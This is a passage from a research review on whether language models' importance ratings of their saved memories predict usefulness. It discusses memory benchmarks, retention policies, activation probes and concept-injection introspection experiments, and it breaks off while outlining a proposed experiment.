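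Liu and colleagues' prompt comes closer to measuring usefulness, because it tells the model to consider whether forgetting the memory would cause errors in later tasks and whether the subject is likely to come up again. But it also reserves ratings of 9 and 10 for core facts about identity, critical constraints and major milestones, and gives dietary restrictions as an example of information that deserves a high score. A model that rates the peanut allergy 9 may just be following these instructions.

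An experimenter could check this by giving the model opposite criteria, which favour practical details over identity and emotion. If the model then rated the server port above the divorce, although neither note nor its use had changed, the ratings would mostly reflect the prompt. They might still be useful, because developers may know from experience which kinds of note help. But that usefulness would come from the developers' knowledge, and a simpler program that sorted notes by topic might do as well.

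### Agreement with people

Coll and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of 22 example memories with ratings by 73 people aged 18 to 70. They read the same background and tried to empathise with the person whose memories they were rating. GPT-4o's ratings consistently fell within one standard deviation of the human average.

This is a loose standard. If people's ratings of a memory had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, any rating from 2.5 to 7.5 would pass. A model that rated every such memory 5 would always pass without distinguishing between them. A rank correlation over the 22 memories would be more informative, as would a count of how often GPT-4o came closer to the average than a typical person did.

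Coll and colleagues wanted human-like ratings because their chatbot is supposed to resemble a particular human. But even if GPT-4o's ratings agree with people's as well as Coll and colleagues say, the 73 people judged the memories from a background description, and GPT-4o could have reached similar ratings by reading the same text. The paper also doesn't report whether either set of ratings predicted which memories would help the chatbot. People might well overrate a dramatic event and underrate a useful detail such as a port number.

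### What a memory is worth

To check a rating, we need a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the note. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, define the value of a memory *M* as the loss it avoids:

$$V(M)=\mathbb{E}[\text{loss without }M]-\mathbb{E}[\text{loss with }M]$$

The loss measures how bad a mistake is, and the expectation is an average over the tasks the agent may face later. If each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0, a memory's value is how much it reduces the failure rate. This value can be negative, as when an outdated note misleads the agent, but a scale from 1 to 10 can't represent negative values.

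Suppose the agent has notes about both the divorce and the server port. The model rates the divorce note 9 and the port note 2. An experimenter then runs the same 20 later tasks with all the notes, without the divorce note and without the port note:

| Notes available | Failures | Average loss | Value of the missing note |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 of 20 | 0.20 | |
| All except the divorce (rating 9) | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
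| All except the port (rating 2) | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The port note is six times as useful on these tasks, so the ratings are in the wrong order. The difference between 4 and 5 failures could easily be luck, since the model might fail a different number on a second run. The difference between 4 and 10 is less likely to be luck. If six tasks changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time.

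The calculation also assumes that every failure does equal harm. The one extra failure might have been a party invitation that the agent addressed to the user and her former husband. If that bothered her as much as ten failed server connections, the divorce note would be worth 10/20, or 0.50, and the order of the ratings would be correct.

Suppose the agent has saved the port number in two notes. As with the two notes about nuts, deleting either one changes nothing, so each copy is worth 4/20 − 4/20 = 0. Deleting both raises the failures to 10, so together they are worth 10/20 − 4/20 = 0.30. A program that deleted every note with a value of zero would remove both and cause six more failures. It should delete one copy and then measure the value of the other again.

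Notes that complement each other cause the opposite error. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent plans three projects using two facts, each of which is true half the time. The right decision on the first project depends on the first fact, and the right decision on the second depends on the second fact. The third project can go ahead only if both facts are true. A wrong decision adds 1/4 to the loss for either of the first two projects and 1/2 for the third. The best plan has an average loss of 3/8 with neither fact, 1/4 with one, and zero with both. Deleting either fact from the full set therefore raises the loss by 1/4, so the two values add up to 1/2, although the two facts together reduce the loss by only 3/8.

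The same example shows that a fact's value depends on the agent. One fact alone is worth 1/8 to an agent that uses it as well as possible, but nothing to an agent that falls back on a default plan whenever either fact is missing. Information may be available to an agent without helping it, as in the cases where agents ignored facts they had retrieved.

A memory's usefulness also depends on what people ask for. If the next 20 tasks were personal letters instead of server maintenance, the divorce note might prevent more failures than the port note. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two memories that each answer one kind of question. If we know only that between 20% and 80% of questions will be of the first kind, either memory could be better, by up to 0.3 in average loss. To give a single rating, the model has to assume some mix of future tasks, and it usually has little information about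 that mix.

Finally, a note can be useful without containing the answer. Suppose the server port could be in any of four files and the agent has time to open only one. A note naming the right file lets the agent find the port every time, even though the note is neither emotional nor central to anyone's identity. In Lin and colleagues' version, where the answer is a single bit and the agent otherwise has to guess, such a note lowers the error rate from 3/8 to zero.

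### Measurements on 3,075 questions

Lin and colleagues measured the value of whole memories on three benchmarks. The questions in LoCoMo are about very long conversations, those in LongMemEval-S are about a user's chats with an assistant, and those in PersonaMem are about preferences that change over time. A DeepSeek model read each history without seeing the questions and wrote notes of at most 4,096 bytes. Two models then answered the questions with no information from the history, with the notes, with passages that a keyword search found in the history, with both notes and passages, or with the whole history. The table gives each model's score with no information from the history, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much each source added.

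| Benchmark and model | Score with nothing | Gain from notes | Gain from search | Gain from both | Gain from whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, DeepSeek Flash | 0.167 | 0.230 | 0.357 | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.331 | 0.365 | 0.313 |
| LongMemEval-S, DeepSeek Flash | 0.080 | 0.308 | 0.330 | 0.518 | 0.588 |
| LongMemEval-S, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.098 | 0.352 | 0.320 | 0.544 | 0.564 |
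| PersonaMem, DeepSeek Flash | 0.457 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| PersonaMem, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.365 | 0.194 | 0.138 | 0.233 | 0.228 |

The same notes can help one model more than another. On PersonaMem, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek scored similarly with the notes (0.559 and 0.581), but GPT-4.1 mini scored lower without them, so it gained more.

On LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of realistic scale, the notes also contained some of the same information as the search results. They raised DeepSeek's score by 0.308 when it had nothing else, but by only 0.188 when it already had the search results.

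A note's measured usefulness also depends partly on the prompt around it. When the instructions required a structured answer with sources, DeepSeek scored 0.090 lower on LoCoMo with the whole history than with the search results. When they asked for a short phrase and placed the question after the evidence, it scored 0.011 higher with the whole history, though the evidence was the same.

These studies don't test importance ratings. They measure the value of a whole set of notes rather than of each note, and the model that wrote the notes never rated them. They do show that the value of notes, which a rating should predict, can be measured and changes with the model, the instructions and the other sources available.

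### Ratings against other ways of choosing

Comparing retention policies, the rules a system uses to decide which memories to keep, is a more indirect test. If a model's importance ratings predict usefulness, a system that relies on them should keep more useful memories than one that ignores them.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, ran several policies through the conversations in LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Before each answer, a policy could keep only the remarks that fit within a fixed number of tokens, and later questions had to be answered from those remarks and any newer ones. The table gives the share of each question's evidence that was still stored.

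| Policy | LoCoMo, 128 tokens | LongMemEval, 256 tokens | LongMemEval, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent remarks | 9.8% | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Recency, relevance and a model's importance ratings | 10.0% | 5.1% | 26.7% |
| The same, with a heuristic in place of the model's ratings | 13.0% | 8.2% | 31.2% |
| Hand-designed score that includes overlap with the question | 40.1% | 31.9% | 54.2% |
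| Policy trained on which remarks had served as evidence | 56.1% | 61.7% | 80.9% |

The model's ratings did about as well as keeping the latest remarks, and slightly worse than the heuristic at all six token limits Kang and colleagues tried. They think this is because the ratings measure how noteworthy a remark is in general, while answering a question requires one particular fact. For example, an emotional event may get a high rating but never come up again.

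That explanation is plausible, but the comparison favors the trained policy, which had access to the current question when it decided what to keep and had been trained on the correct evidence for other questions. Much of its lead may come from matching remarks to the question, which an importance rating can't do. The score that included the model's ratings also barely beat recency, which is odd because relevance alone should have helped. Perhaps the other two components of the score outweighed relevance. A cleaner test would keep the whole formula and shuffle the ratings among the remarks. If the results stayed the same, the ratings would be contributing nothing.

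Kang and colleagues also built small problems that a computer could solve exactly, each with six memories, room to keep three, and nine rounds of demand. A program that always made the best choice for the current round did as well as possible when demand stayed the same, but fell 31.5% short on average when demand shifted. So even a perfect rating of a memory's current value could be a poor guide to whether to keep it.

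Yang and colleagues report the best result for ratings. They removed the model's importance score from their system and measured how closely its answers on LoCoMo matched the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version | One fact | Several facts | Open-domain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26.7 | 37.6 | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| Without the model's importance score | 21.7 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
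| Without the memory system | 9.6 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 5.3 |

The importance score clearly matters to this system. But on open-domain questions, removing it hurt performance more than removing the whole memory system, which suggests that other parts had stopped working properly. This makes sense because the system uses the score to sort memories into layers, retrieve them and decide which ones to delete. Shuffling the ratings would again be a better control, since it would keep the rest of the system working.

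Yang and colleagues' system also beat deleting memories at random, deleting the oldest and deleting the least recently used, at every capacity from 20 to 240 memories. This compares complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. They also note that the system forgot none of the memories in its top layer and 65% of those in its bottom layer. But the importance scores both define the layers and affect what the system forgets. The pattern therefore shows that the system follows its scores, which it could do even if they predicted usefulness poorly.

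Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They ranked memories by the model's ratings alone, by similarity to the user's profile alone, or by both, and tested each version on the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S. They also tested searching everything without ranking.

| How the system ranked memories | Correct answers | Time to answer all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings only | 86.1% | 15 minutes |
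| Similarity to the user's profile only | 86.7% | 88 minutes |
| Both | 86.4% | 13 minutes |
| No ranking, full search | 88.8% | 56 minutes |

The first three differ by about three questions in 500, so the ratings had no visible effect on accuracy. A large effect was unlikely because the system never deletes anything, and it can still look for an underrated note in a slower tier. The running times are better evidence that the ratings helped. When the system ranked memories by similarity alone, it apparently had to search the slower tiers much more often. The ratings seem to have put more of the needed memories in the faster tiers, although this also depends on the model correctly judging when it had found enough.

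Whether an agent should keep everything depends on how it uses the record. Full search did best in Liu and colleagues' comparison. In Yang and colleagues' study, the model answered 54.8% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly with the whole history in its context and 68.5% with their memory system. On the same benchmark, however, Lin and colleagues found that giving the model the whole history worked better than combining notes and search. The systems differed in too many ways to say why the results conflict. Keeping a full record takes few resources and is fairly safe, but having the model read all of it takes a lot of computation and sometimes makes its answers worse.

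### Keeping a note without using it

In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) build a system around this distinction. After a user changes jobs, her old employer is no longer the right answer to "Where do I work?" but does answer "Where did I work before?" The system therefore keeps both the old and new employers in an archive. When a question arrives, a model picks out the relevant facts and marks any that a newer fact has replaced. The system then leaves out the replaced facts unless the question is about the past.

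Li and Li tested what happened when they switched off parts of the system, using GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Version | Long conversation (86 questions) | Updated facts (78) | Chains of facts (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9% | 93.6% | 74.0% |
| The model picks facts without seeing the question | 77.9% | 82.1% | 56.0% |
| Replaced facts stay in use | 68.6% | 60.3% | 51.0% |

The middle row is the most relevant to importance ratings, because a model that rates a note when the system saves it doesn't have the later question either. Performance was 12 to 18 percentage points lower without the question, even though a later step in the system still had access to it. The last row shows that true but outdated facts can do a lot of harm when the model receives them. A single rating can't represent a fact that should be used for one question and left out for another.

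The question sets are small, and all 86 questions in the first set come from one conversation. Models from the same family also picked the memories, answered the questions and, for the first two sets, graded the answers. But the differences are large, and the pattern was the same on chains of facts, where a simple text-matching rule graded the answers.

Separating storage from use also limits the damage from a model's poor judgement. Lin and colleagues describe a model that revised its notes to help with a research plan and dropped a paragraph that another project's report needed. When they put the paragraph back, everything still fitted within the size limit, so the model hadn't needed to drop it. If the model had kept an archive, a later search might have found the paragraph.

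### How to test the ratings themselves

None of these studies correlates a model's ratings of individual notes with the measured usefulness of the same notes. Lin and colleagues mention a related attempt by Annapureddy and Thamatani, who scored the quality of an agent's memory but could not show that the score predicted performance on outside tasks. This null result concerns a different kind of score, so we can infer little from it about importance ratings.

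A sound study must first keep the ratings from influencing the outcome. In a system like Coll's, a note with a low rating is less likely to reach the model, so deleting it may change nothing. The low rating would then look accurate only because the system had acted on it. The experimenter should collect the ratings in advance and hide them from the agent, then either give it every note or choose notes by a method that doesn't use the ratings.

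Measuring usefulness well takes many runs. With 40 notes, 200 later tasks and five runs per task, testing the full set and then each deletion requires 41,000 answers. The experimenter should also delete overlapping notes together, as the example of the two copies of the port number shows. Splitting the tasks in half and comparing the values from each half would show how reliable the measurements are. If different notes proved useful in each half, no rating could be expected to predict the measured values well.

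Tests of whether a memory is useful should use real requests that users made later. Benchmarks often test recall of a fact from an old conversation, which favours notes with names and dates and gives no credit to a note that helps the agent choose a kinder tone. Some failures should count more than others, and researchers should set the weights before anyone sees the results.

To find out where the ratings come from, the experimenter could collect them with a list of criteria, with the opposite criteria and with no criteria. The experimenter should also have a model from another company rate the same notes, and use a simple formula to predict usefulness from each note's topic, length, age and number of mentions. If the agent's ratings predicted usefulness no better than the other model's ratings or the formula, they wouldn't be evidence of privileged access.

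An experimenter could apply the change test here too, by telling the model that the user's next 20 tasks will all involve her server and then asking for the ratings again. If the ratings are predictions of usefulness, the port number should now score well above the divorce. If the model still gives the divorce a 9 and the port number a 2, its ratings measure something other than expected usefulness.

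## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who run a model on their own computers can look inside it for evidence that its statements about memory reflect more than the text of its notes. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and researchers can record or change these numbers as the model runs. Fu and colleagues traced the feeling of knowing to particular layers this way.

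A model can only base its reports of a memory's importance on an internal signal if that signal exists, so it makes sense to look for the signal first.

### Which steps in a solution matter

One careful search for such a signal examined written reasoning instead of saved notes. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) had five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters solve mathematics problems. The models' solutions averaged 68 to 191 steps, each roughly a sentence long.

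The researchers defined importance by removal. They kept problems that a model solved with its written reasoning and usually failed without it. They cut each solution off once the model had enough to answer, then looked for a small set of steps that would still do the job. Continuing from those steps alone, the model had to give the right answer in at least four of five attempts. The steps also had to be something the model might plausibly have written, which rules out a "solution" that just states the answer:

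$$\text{attainability}=1-\frac{P_{\text{set}}-P_{\text{full}}}{P_{\text{answer}}-P_{\text{full}}}$$

Each *P* is a perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. If the perplexity is 2 for the full solution, 12 for the bare answer and 3.5 for the shortened solution, attainability is 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85, just above the required 0.8.

They removed sets of steps because removing a single step rarely changed the answer. Other steps usually supplied what was missing, as with the two notes about nuts. They labeled steps "removable" if the search discarded them at once because they had little measured influence on the answer, and "important" if they were still needed at the end. They left the rest unlabeled. The labels would be hard to guess from the wording. For example, "Let's analyze" was removable in one solution, and "Let's compute vectors" was important in another.

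They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Half of the labelled steps in each test were important, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's activations for the step, computed with all the preceding text | 80–84% |
| Activations for the step on its own | 57–76% |
| The text of the whole solution, read by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60% at most |

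The probes worked without the later steps, which Gemini could read.

Still, the comparison was uneven, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled steps while Gemini had only written instructions. On the larger set of problems, probes that received a step without its context scored 69% to 73% for three of the five models, so a reader could learn a fair amount about these labels from single sentences. The researchers also trained a small language model on the text. It did worse than the full probes, but a large model with the same training would be a stronger baseline.

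The search ranked steps by gradients, which measure how much a small change to one step would alter the probabilities of later ones. Gradients depend on the model's internals, so there was also a risk of circularity: the probes might have learned to recognise the ranking method instead of importance. Nikankin and colleagues therefore made new labels by trying removals in random order, without gradients. Probes trained on these labels still reached 75% to 83%, while probes trained on meaningless labels stayed at 50%. This addresses the circularity fairly well. The scores may still be slightly too high, because each is the best that a probe reached on the test steps at any point in training, and because steps from the same solution could apparently appear in both training and test sets.

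A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about importance, but not that the model uses it. When the researchers ran one model's solutions through another model, probes on the second model's activations predicted the first model's labels just as well. These models therefore get similar information from reading the same text, so a model's report based on that information would be no better than one from a good outside reader.

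The study also has no self-reports. The judge that read the text was a different model, so the gap between 60% and 80% doesn't measure the difference between what a model represents and what it can say. To measure that, researchers would have to ask each model which of its own steps it could do without, and compare its answers with the predictions of its own probe.

Applying the result to saved notes requires another assumption, because the steps mattered for a problem the model already had in its context. A note may matter only for a request the user hasn't made yet, so the activations may contain no comparable signal until then.

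### Rerunning the reasoning without a sentence

Deleting a sentence from a finished solution leaves everything that followed from it in place. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured importance by letting the rest change too. They had a model continue its reasoning 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, when it could write something else instead. Then they compared the final answers *a*:

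$$\text{importance}=\sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

They counted only the reruns in which the replacement sentence differed enough in meaning from the original. Otherwise, an important sentence would look unimportant whenever the model just reworded it.

Suppose a model has to say how many binary digits a number has. Without a certain sentence, it answers 20 in 80% of runs and 19 in 20%. With the sentence, it answers 20 in 30% of runs and 19 in 70%. The sentence's importance is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. A sentence that made no difference to the answers would score zero.

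On this measure, sentences where the model set out a plan or questioned an earlier step mattered more than calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues instead stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations mattered most. The results are compatible because a plan determines which calculations the model will do, but once those are written, the model can answer without the plan. So even within a single piece of reasoning, which sentence is most important depends on what the measurement holds fixed.

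They also found attention heads, which they called receiver heads, that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, largely the same ones from head to head. The attention a sentence got from these heads would be a poor rating of its importance, because the rank correlation between that attention and the sentence's effect on later sentences was only 0.22. Most of the evidence comes from 20 solutions by one model with 14 billion parameters.

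The removal test for saved notes could borrow this idea by rerunning the whole conversation without a note, instead of only the final request.

### Concept injection

To find out whether internal states affect reports, researchers can change a state and ask the model about it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models:

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activations in one layer just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The difference is a vector *v* that represents bread.

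2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.

3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question to the end of the reply, replace the layer's activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.

4. Count a success only if the model says that it detects a thought before it mentions bread, and then identifies the thought correctly.

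The order in the last step matters because once a model has written about bread for no reason, it can infer from its own text that something is wrong, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best injection layer and strength. None of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% is probably a little high, since Lindsey picked the best of many combinations of layer and strength, each with 50 trials. He tested models that came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

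To test whether injected vectors simply make models more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The models didn't say yes more often. The vector might also make a model more likely to write about bread, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring bread up. To test this, Lindsey told the model to pick any topic if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to mention bread. Opus 4.1 still claimed detection in 18% of 50 trials.

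Much of what a model writes about an injection may still be confabulation. In one successful trial, the model called the injected thought "overly intense", a description the experiment could not check.

### Did you mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to memory monitoring, because the model must answer a question about something it has apparently just done. The experimenter shows the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and asks what word comes to mind, but writes the model's reply for it, perhaps "bread". The experimenter then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

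The models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident. That alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone can see that "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a painting.

Lindsey then ran the conversation again and injected the bread vector while the model processed the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. The text was the same, but the model more often said it had meant to say "bread", and it made up reasons why bread had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other models showed a smaller one.

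Injecting the vector only during the user's follow-up question did not produce a similar effect, so the model wasn't accepting the word merely because the concept of bread was active when it answered. Lindsey also compared the result with injections of unrelated concepts and checked that the model could still repeat the original sentence.

This is source monitoring that doesn't depend on the transcript. In Ranjan and colleagues' experiment, anyone could see from the transcript who had first written a word. Here the transcript shows the assistant saying "bread" with or without an injection, so an outside reader would have no reason to answer differently in either case. The model's answer depends on earlier activations, which are available at later tokens through the KV cache. By changing those activations, the experimenter gave the model something like a false memory of an intention.

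However, the model may not have consulted an intention. Lindsey injected the vector into the words of the sentence, so the model may have treated the sentence as partly about bread. When the user asked about the reply, the model could have judged afresh that "bread" fitted the sentence. Its ability to repeat the sentence word for word doesn't rule this out. One way to check is to ask the model whether bread is a natural association with the sentence, without mentioning what anyone meant to say. If the injection changed that answer just as much, it would have altered the model's reading of the sentence rather than its memory of what it intended.

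In the "bread" experiment, the effect was strongest when the injection was slightly over halfway through the layers of Opus 4.1. Injecting about two-thirds of the way through, where the model best detected injected thoughts, had no useful effect. Lindsey infers that models have several narrow mechanisms instead of one general ability to introspect. A model that can tell whether it meant to write a word may therefore be unable to tell how much a note influences it.

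### A change that is over before the question

In the detection experiment, the injection continued while the model answered, so the model could have been responding to something happening at that moment. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first turn of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model whether there had been one. The wording of the first turn was fixed, so the only trace of the concept was in the KV cache.

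Without any background material, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The model could therefore detect a change in stored information after the change was over, but its answers barely showed this without the document.

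It is less clear what made a prompt effective. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked more vaguely whether a concept seemed especially salient, accuracy was 68% to 84%, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy was highest when meaningless filler replaced the document. On Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

The Qwen model also favored "yes" more strongly in some intermediate layers than in its final answer. A method called the logit lens converts an intermediate layer's activations into a provisional answer. In some of the later layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, but it dropped sharply in the last two or three. Similarly, a model that denies having a memory could contain evidence of that memory that doesn't show up in its answer.

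Injection barely changed answers to plain factual control questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on control questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on the introspection question was 39.1 points. Some of the effect may therefore come from a general change in how the model answers when it is unsure.

### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

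Models seem to be better at noticing that a concept has been injected than at identifying which one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's detection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

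When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things rather than concepts related to the injected one. Qwen said "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial knowledge of the injected concept, we would expect related guesses, such as "butter" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's "Ok." earlier in the conversation with the concept, such as "Bread." This hint did not lead either model to report an injection when there was none. When there was one, the hint raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points for Qwen, and detection by at most 11.4. This suggests that the model detects a disturbance internally and then uses any available clues to infer what it might be.

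This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people have a real reaction but invent the explanation for it. Something similar could happen with memories. A model might have a vague internal signal that one of its notes is affecting it strongly. If asked which note, it might name the peanut allergy, much as it might say "apple", because allergies are the sort of thing people call important.

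Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least for some concepts. With the best prompt, their Qwen model picked the injected concept from a list of nine 99.9% of the time when it was programming and 89% of the time when it was death, but never when it was cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that steering a model towards a concept makes it more likely to mention that concept, whether or not it recognises the concept as injected. Stopping the injection before asking the question weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because the cached activations still bias the model towards the concept.

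Qwen's detection results also seem to partly reflect a tendency to say yes in this kind of conversation. At many layers, it claimed that another model had an injected thought about as often as it claimed to have one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials. It also agreed, in 16.3% of coherent trials, that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the best layers, it reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made any of these other claims, so the tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole 53.9% detection rate, but not all of that rate is evidence of introspection.

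### The role of training after pretraining

Detection seems to depend heavily on post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Lindsey found that models without it often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none, and no such model correctly identified injections more often than it raised false alarms. Versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes did better than the released versions and sometimes raised many false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, can bring detection above chance.

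Post-training might create the ability, or it might only teach a model to say no by default, so that a "yes" becomes informative. The hidden "yes" in the Qwen model suggests that reporting is at least part of the problem. Either way, two models with similar internal signals could say very different things about their memories because their developers trained them differently.

### How a change becomes a report

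*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) traced part of how an internal change leads to an answer. The researchers gave three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters a list of ten words, and either injected a concept at one word or did nothing. The model had to identify the affected word or answer "none". The researchers took its answer from the probabilities at the first output position, so it couldn't use its own earlier output as a clue.

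The models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. These averages somewhat overstate the models' accuracy across concepts, because Zou and colleagues had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance. False alarms were a problem in some versions. When shuffled digits labelled the positions, the Llama model correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

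The researchers then replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads with outputs from another run. In each model, a set of 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, affected whether the model reported any change. The researchers called these gate heads. One or two heads in a later layer, which they called router heads, affected which position the model named.

The clearest test combined the two. In a run without an injection, the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at, say, word 3, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at word 7. The models then named word 7 in 38% to 40% of trials and word 3 in 3% to 5%. This is strong evidence of a causal route from these heads to the report, because changing their outputs changed the report predictably while the text stayed the same.

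Macar and colleagues had found that individual attention heads contributed almost nothing to detection, and that disabling whole attention layers had little effect. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the discrepancy. If an injection continues during the reply, as in Lindsey's original experiment, the signal is already present where the model writes its answer. In the ten-word task, attention has to carry the signal from an earlier word to the end of the prompt. A report about a saved note would also need attention to carry information forward, so the heads that Zou and colleagues found are a better place to look for a route from memory to report.

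### Neurofeedback

In human neurofeedback, people see a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to recognise or control it. Lindsey describes how Ji-An and colleagues adapted this for language models. They chose a direction in the model's activations and gave the model example texts, each labelled with where the model's activations for that text fell along the direction. The model learned to predict the labels for new texts and could also shift its activations along the direction on request.

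Lindsey points out that the model could have produced the first result by learning from the meaning of the examples rather than by measuring its own activations. Suppose the direction separates cheerful texts from gloomy ones. The model could learn that cheerful examples have high labels and give the next cheerful text a high label, as could another reader with no access to the activations. A better test would keep the text fixed, change the activations along the chosen direction, and check whether the predicted label changes to match.

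The second result concerns control. In Lindsey's version, he told a model to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. The aquarium pattern in its activations was stronger than when he told it not to think about them. To explain this, he tentatively suggests that a model may compute how "attention-worthy" a piece of text is and store the result in its keys, where it would attract or repel later attention. This is still only a hypothesis, but if it's right, the KV cache would contain a rating of the text's importance.

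### The objection that injected states are artificial

Nobody adds vectors to a model's activations in ordinary use, and training doesn't prepare the model for them. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments may therefore misrepresent what models can do with states that arise naturally. A model might notice an added vector because the vector is unlike anything it normally processes. Similarly, a person would notice an electric shock but might not know which of her memories made her choose a lemon cake.

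Zou and colleagues discuss two related criticisms. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that the results are consistent with generic anomaly detection, and ask for evidence that one process in the model monitors another. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations counts as introspection if the report depends on it through an internal route and doesn't just translate it into words. Hahami and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions partly measure a general shift towards "yes". The ten-word task addresses this criticism reasonably well, since a general tendency to say yes can't pick out the right word.

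That reply is fair about the definition of introspection, but it doesn't help much with stated importance, because a mechanism that detects when something strange happens can't rank ten ordinary notes.

The "bread" experiment is less open to the objection that it is artificial, because models disown words that someone else has written into their replies even when nothing is injected. The experiment injects a vector only to find out what models rely on when they do this. There is also a plausible reason for models to have this ability, since checking whether a word fits what came before helps them predict text and may help them resist users who write part of a reply to get round their rules.

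Researchers could make the changes less artificial by using activations the model produced itself. For instance, they could take the cached activations for the allergy note from a conversation in which the allergy kept coming up, and use them to replace the same note's activations in a neutral conversation.

### Which of the four tests do these results meet?

The probes and the resampling measure involve no self-reports, so the tests don't apply to them. The other results compare as follows:

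| Report | Accuracy | Change | Outside reader | Causal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injected concept (Lindsey) | About 20% at best, with no false alarms | Yes | Yes | Yes for detection, unclear for naming |
| Whether the model meant a word (Lindsey) | Usually right, but injection can fool it | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the model may have reread the sentence differently |
| An injection in an earlier turn (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | From chance to 84% on the main model, depending on the prompt | Yes | Yes | Probably, though some control questions also shift |
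| Detection in large open models (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 54% for detection and 14% for naming | Yes, for detection | Yes, at the better layers | Yes for detection at some layers, but not for naming |
| The position of an injection (Zou and colleagues) | 44–66% on average, where a guess scores 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes, through particular attention heads |
| A label for the model's own activations (Ji-An and colleagues) | The model can learn it from examples | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

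The injection experiments pass the outside-reader test because the text is the same with and without the injection, so another reader couldn't detect the injection from the text. This is real, though unreliable, evidence of privileged access. Lindsey also requires that the model internally represent that it is in a certain state before putting this into words, and he doesn't claim to have shown this directly.

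The work on step importance found a signal but did not ask models to report it, and the injection experiments asked models to report things other than importance.

### The missing experiment

Bringing the two together would mean changing the internal importance signal of a memory, holding the text fixed, and seeing whether the stated importance follows. None of these studies did so. It could work like this:

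1. Give a model ten notes that look about equally important, such as preferences about food, travel and music. Measure each note's influence by removing it and rerunning many requests. Repeat this with many sets of notes.

2. Train a probe to predict the measured influence from the model's activations while it reads the notes, and use it to find a direction that goes with high influence.

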